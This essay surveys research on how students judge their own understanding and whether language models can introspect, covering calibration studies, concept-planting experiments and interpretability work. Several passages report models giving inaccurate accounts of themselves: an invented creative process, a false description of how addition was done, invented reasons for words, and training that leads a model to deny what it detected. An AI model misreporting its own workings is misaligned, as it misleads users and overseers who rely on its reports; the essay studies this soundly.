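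Summaries work in a similar way. In two experiments, Thiede and Anderson (2003, *Summarizing can improve metacomprehension accuracy*) found that students judged their understanding much more accurately after writing summaries, but only if they had read all the texts before summarising any of them. Anderson and Thiede (2008, *Why Do Delayed Summaries Improve Metacomprehension Accuracy?*) suggest this is because students who summarised a text immediately tended to judge their understanding by the details they could produce, while those who waited relied more on the gist. Straight after reading, a student can repeat phrases from a text they haven't understood, but later they have forgotten many of those phrases and have to rely on whatever they took in.

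In 2020 researchers combined 28 comparisons of this kind, with 2,236 students in all. Without an exercise, average accuracy was 0.14, meaning students put about 57% of pairs in the right order. With an exercise, it was 0.41, or about 70% of pairs. The table gives the size of each improvement in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Exercise | Improvement in judgement | 95% confidence interval |
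| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning that the test will require inferences, with sample questions | 0.84 | 0.40 to 1.27 |
| Completing a diagram after a delay | 0.72 | 0.22 to 1.21 |
| Writing a summary after a delay | 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.77 |
| Drawing a map of the concepts while reading | 0.47 | −0.08 to 1.03 |
| Writing keywords after a delay | 0.34 | 0.08 to 0.61 |
| Explaining the text to oneself while reading | 0.34 | −0.20 to 0.89 |
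| Reading the text twice | 0.32 | 0.02 to 0.61 |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the exercises means little. Only two comparisons tested explaining to oneself, one favourable and one slightly unfavourable, so we can't tell whether it helps people judge their understanding. It does seem to help them learn. In another analysis of 69 results, students prompted to explain things to themselves learned more, by 0.55 standard deviations. A speaker who explains the seasons step by step may therefore come to understand them better without becoming a better judge of their own understanding.

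The exercise at the top of the table doesn't require students to write anything. Students often judge their understanding of a text by how well they remember it, because they assume that is what understanding means. Once they know they will have to draw conclusions from the text, they judge themselves by whether they could do that. So a speaker has good reason to think of a what-if question before deciding how well they understand something, even if they don't answer it in full.

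Speaking may also be less useful than writing. When researchers asked 102 students to summarise texts aloud, in writing or not at all, those who wrote were clearly better at judging their understanding than those who did neither. Those who spoke came in between, but the study was too small to show whether speaking helped. Students who paused longer before starting a summary tended to do worse on that text, so hesitation can be a useful warning.

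A student with perfect accuracy by this measure could still overrate their understanding of every text.

### Who marks the answers

Judging the answers to all these tests also takes understanding. Suppose a speaker wrongly believes that the Earth's axis rocks during the year, leaning towards the sun in June, standing upright in March and September, and leaning away in December. They can still restate the sentence, explain how the height of the sun changes, say that there would be no seasons without a tilt and that Australia has summer in December, reject the false version about distance, and correctly predict the noon sun in Quito. If they mark their own answers, they will probably give themselves full marks.

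Self-tests are good at showing people that they have nothing to say or that two of their beliefs conflict, but bad at revealing a mistake that fits everything else they believe. People can't solve this by testing their ability to mark the tests, because they would have to mark that test too, and so on without end.

An outside check can stop this regress because it often takes much less understanding than the thing it checks. If the axis stood upright in March, the North Pole would point about 23 degrees away from the Pole Star, but the star stays almost directly above the pole all year. A person can see this on any clear night without understanding the seasons, although they may need an astronomer to tell them that it matters. They only need to compare a few numbers in a table of the sun's height to check the prediction about Quito.

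Other people can help as well. According to Grimm, Zagzebski also thinks shared practices let people find and correct their mistakes. Grimm objects that astrology and voodoo are shared practices too, and may feel just as convincing to the people who take part. An astrologer who asks another to check a horoscope may get a confident but worthless confirmation.

Agreement alone is not a reliable sign that speakers understand what they are saying, but practices differ in what counts as a mistake. People who make tables of the sun's height have to correct them if the sun turns out to be somewhere else, while almost any week could fit a horoscope that predicts a challenging one. Before asking someone to check a claim, a speaker can ask that person what would show it was wrong.

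## Whether a language model can tell whether it understands

A language model asked whether it understands why the Earth has seasons will probably say yes. People who can explain something usually say they understand it, so "I understand this" is a likely continuation of many prompts, and a model could produce it whether or not it was true. A model can also learn from its training to reply that it is only a program and understands nothing, so that reply is no better evidence.

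Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, show how easily a model can produce a false report about itself. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model described jotting down words, picturing the animals on the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times, though it had no way to read anything aloud. It had presumably learned to describe its work the way human writers describe theirs.

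### When a self-report counts as evidence

A model's report about its own internal state is good evidence if it meets three conditions:

1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends on the state it describes, so that if the state had been different, the report would have been different too.
3. The model could not have produced it from its training text or the visible conversation alone.

Comșa and Shanahan require only the first two. Their example of real introspection involves temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of each next piece of text is. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro write a sentence about elephants and judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and judged the setting low because the sentence was plain and factual. At a high setting, it wrote a strange sentence about stampeding hordes and correctly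 judged the setting high.

The temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence affected the judgement, so the second condition holds. But anyone who read the two sentences could have made the same guess. Similarly, a person may realise they are angry only when they hear themselves shouting. This can be useful, but anyone else who hears the shouting can learn the same thing.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey (2026) requires a model's description of its own state to be accurate and to depend on that state. He also requires the model to register the state before describing it. Suppose researchers make a model prone to say "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and finish with "love" because it is prone to say that word. Lindsey's last requirement rules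 out such cases, because the answer is accurate and depends on the state, but the model may not have recognised anything about itself.

### How well models judge their own answers

Most experiments have tested models' reports about simpler things than understanding, such as whether an answer is right. These experiments are still relevant on the ability account, because a model that could tell whether it understood a subject should be able to predict which questions on that subject it would answer correctly.

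Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, provided the questions were in the right format. The researchers also trained models to estimate, before proposing an answer, whether they knew it. The estimates rose appropriately when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint, but were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

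*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. Like people, they were too confident on hard tests and not confident enough on easy ones. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that the guess was within a year of the true age. Their estimates averaged 34.2%, but the chance was only 9.6% according to official life tables.

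Newer models can do about as well as a person. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 questions with four options each. Some were almost impossible to answer without looking something up, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. For each answer, the researchers calculated

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 80% sure gets 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Someone who guessed every answer and always claimed to be 25% sure would average 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question averaged 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser. One volunteer is a thin basis for comparison, and the score also rewards knowing more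 answers, so it doesn't measure self-knowledge alone.

Models are much worse at predicting whether they can solve a research problem. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. They excluded 13, mostly because the problems were already solved or badly stated. The model then tried to solve the other 87:

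| Chance the model gave itself | Problems | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model solved nine open problems, which is impressive, but its estimates implied that it would solve about 54. The estimates were still useful for choosing which problems to try first. If we pick one problem it solved and one it didn't, there is a 71% chance that it had given the solved one the higher estimate. Ben was also overconfident but surer of the answers he got right.

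The overconfidence may be partly due to how the model chose the problems. If some of its estimates were too high and others too low, keeping only problems with high estimates would have favored the ones it overestimated. But Khaitan and colleagues found that the model also often mistook a plausible first step for a whole proof. It reduced the problem it was 90% sure of to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. People make a similar mistake when they think they can explain how a zip works because they know the slider joins the teeth.

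### Where a model's confidence comes from

A model's confidence can match its accuracy even if it has no access to its own internal states, because some questions are obviously harder than others. For example, it is harder to guess a stranger's age at death to within one year than to within twenty. To find out whether a model's confidence depends on its internal states, researchers have to examine those states.

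Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, did this mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. They found that the model assesses an answer right after processing it, before reaching the request for a confidence rating, and stores the result at the line break after the answer. When they replaced the activity at that line break with activity from a question the model was unsure about, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Activity from a question the model was sure about raised it.

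The model's confidence also depended on more than the probabilities it had assigned to the words of the answer. A model that relied only on those probabilities would be rather like a person who judges their understanding by processing fluency.

These results are good evidence that the second condition holds for confidence. However, the model receives its answer as text, and its internal activity would be the same if a person had typed the same answer in the same place. So it is assessing the answer using what it knows about the subject, and doesn't need access to how it produced the answer.

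### Familiar names

Models also have internal signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found such signals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model tends to decline questions about a person, but a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, sets off a signal that suppresses this tendency, so the model answers. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* mentions that Javier Ferrando and colleagues found corresponding signals in a much smaller model and tested these signals by intervening on them.

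The signal in Claude seems to work separately from whatever retrieves facts about the person. A familiar name may therefore suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the fact it needs, and the model may then invent one. This could happen if someone asks about a researcher whose name appears often in the training text but whose papers the model doesn't know.

People make similar mistakes. A guest at a party may hear a novelist's name, say "Oh yes, I love her books", and then be unable to name one. Recognising a name is usually a sign of knowing something about the person, and finding a chapter familiar is usually a sign of having read it, but neither shows whether someone can answer a question about the person or the chapter. The signal therefore lets a model monitor itself roughly, but it tracks something closer to familiarity than to understanding.

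### Describing how it reached an answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a separately calculated last digit, but it described carrying the one. Lindsey and colleagues found that the part of the model that adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model calculated the year of a citation or filled in a spreadsheet, so the method seems to be general.

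The model's false description of how it added probably comes from the many explanations of addition in its training text. It does correctly explain why the answer is 95. An adult who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 might similarly explain the answer by adding up seven eights, even though they didn't work it out that way. The false report therefore shows that the model is wrong about how it adds, not that it fails to understand addition. The report can still mislead a user into trusting the model with longer sums.

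Models have done better when human text could not supply the answer. Lindsey describes an experiment in which Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller model to make choices using random weights. For example, a model might learn to give a lot of weight to how quiet a flat is and very little to its size. The models could then report their weights accurately without seeing any of their choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have copied them from what people usually say about flats. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that training may have stored facts about the model's preferences that it then recalls. Similarly, someone who knows they are a nervous driver may be remembering this rather than observing how they make decisions on the road.

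### Whether a model knows itself better than outsiders do

Another approach is to compare a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in imaginary situations, and trained a second on examples of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model's predictions were more accurate. Comșa and Shanahan note that the effect was small and held only for short tasks.

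The first model may simply have worked out what it would do. A person who wants to know whether they would laugh at a joke can imagine hearing it, which an outsider can't do for them. Singh and colleagues accept that this gives the model access that an outsider lacks, but say the model doesn't need to represent its own states. It only has to run the process it would run anyway.

In 2025 Song and colleagues tested what models could report about their own knowledge of language and found no sign that they had special access to it. According to Lindsey, models predicted other models better the more similar they were, and each model predicted itself no better than this similarity would explain. A twin might likewise predict a person's taste in music without access to their thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) note in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that some of the models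 in this work were fairly small, so larger ones might do better.

A model can also seem to report its internal activity when it is only responding to the text. In 2025 Li Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences according to a model's internal activity and showed it some of the labelled sentences as examples. The model could then predict the labels of new sentences. The sentences described people's actions, such as telling a crying baby "I hate you". The labels tended to follow meaning, such as whether the action was wrong, so the model could have predicted them from the text alone.

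Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels that still came from the model's activity but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The model then did little better than if it had always given the more common label. For another set of labels, a simple program given only the words did at least as well as the model. The original result therefore doesn't meet the third condition.

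### Planting a concept

Lindsey avoided this problem by changing a model's internal activity without changing the text. The main experiment had four steps:

1. Record the model's activity when someone asks it about a word, such as "bread", and subtract its average activity for other words. The result is a pattern that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can plant thoughts in it, and ask whether it detects one.
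3. On some trials, add the pattern to the model's activity as it reads the question and answers.
4. Count a success only if the model reports a planted thought before mentioning the word, and then names it correctly.

At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without a planted thought, it never claimed to detect one. The planted patterns also didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions. Its successes meet all three conditions, because it was right, its answer changed with its activity, and nothing in the conversation revealed the word.

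The model failed far more often than it succeeded. When Lindsey planted "ocean", it once denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the planted concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted a random word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had planted the same concept in the model's activity before the word appeared, the model more often claimed to have meant it, and sometimes invented a reason. Planting the concept after the word had no such effect. The model apparently used its earlier activity to judge whether it had meant to say the word. Its invented reasons resemble those that people gave for choosing photographs they had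 rejected.

Other researchers have since repeated the main experiment on models whose internal workings anyone can examine. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports the effect in Qwen-32B and signs of it in two larger models. Lederman and Mahowald planted 821 concepts in even larger versions of Qwen and Llama. At the best point in the network, Qwen reported a planted thought on 53.9% of the trials with a coherent answer, but it named the right concept on at most 13.9%. When it named the wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd and then guess what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people make up explanations of their own thinking.

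Some of Qwen's reports were plainly false. At one setting, a planted concept led it to claim on 29% of trials that it could feel it had hands, and to agree on 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported planted thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a general tendency to say yes to strange questions doesn't explain the whole effect at that setting.

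*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how a version of Gemma detects planted concepts. Some parts of the model respond to the disturbance a planted concept causes and suppress later parts that promote the answer "no". Before its further training, the model claimed to detect a planted concept about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. After the training, it made no false claims, but at one setting it detected only 10.8% of planted concepts. When the researchers suppressed the activity that makes the model refuse requests, it detected 63.8%, with 7.3% false claims. A model's training can therefore lead it to deny detecting something even when it has detected it.

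Singh and colleagues question whether models detect changes to their internal activity or just notice anything unusual. They added trials in which they planted no thought but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama and Qwen models that had seemed to detect planted thoughts often reported one in these trials too. When given a choice between a planted thought, a manipulated prompt and neither, the models could not reliably tell the first two apart. Success in the original test can therefore come from a general sensitivity to anything odd. The models may still be capable of introspection, since a person can notice a strange thought without knowing where it came from. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat their test on the Claude model that Lindsey studied.

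Even a model that always noticed planted concepts might not notice when it had misunderstood something. A planted concept doesn't fit the rest of what the model is processing, but a misunderstanding may. The student who thought that a weight on a spring had no acceleration at its lowest point didn't sense anything wrong, because the idea followed from a rule the student trusted. A model could go wrong in the same way without any unusual activity.

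To find such mistakes, a model would have to test itself, as people do. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that it could answer the same question several times and lower its confidence if the answers disagree. But a model that makes the same mistake every time would pass this test, so it would need an outside check. A computer program provided one for Khaitan and colleagues' nine solutions by checking the proofs.

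### Whether the model feels anything

These experiments concern functional self-monitoring, in which part of a system registers one of the system's states and affects what the system reports. Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that would print "my activations were altered" whenever a measure of internal activity rose above a certain level. Its reports could be accurate, and they would depend on a state that nobody could infer from the conversation. Few people would think the rule feels anything, so meeting the three conditions is not enough to show experience.

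Failing to meet them doesn't show that experience is absent, either. A baby can presumably feel pain without being able to report it, and adults often describe their own minds wrongly.

When Lindsey planted the concept of constellations, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that it felt "a sudden awareness" of them. Lindsey knew what the planted pattern represented and so could confirm that the model had detected and named the concept, but had no such way to check its claim about how it felt. To run the same experiment on feelings, a researcher would need to know which internal activity, if any, amounts to a feeling in a language model, and nobody knows this.
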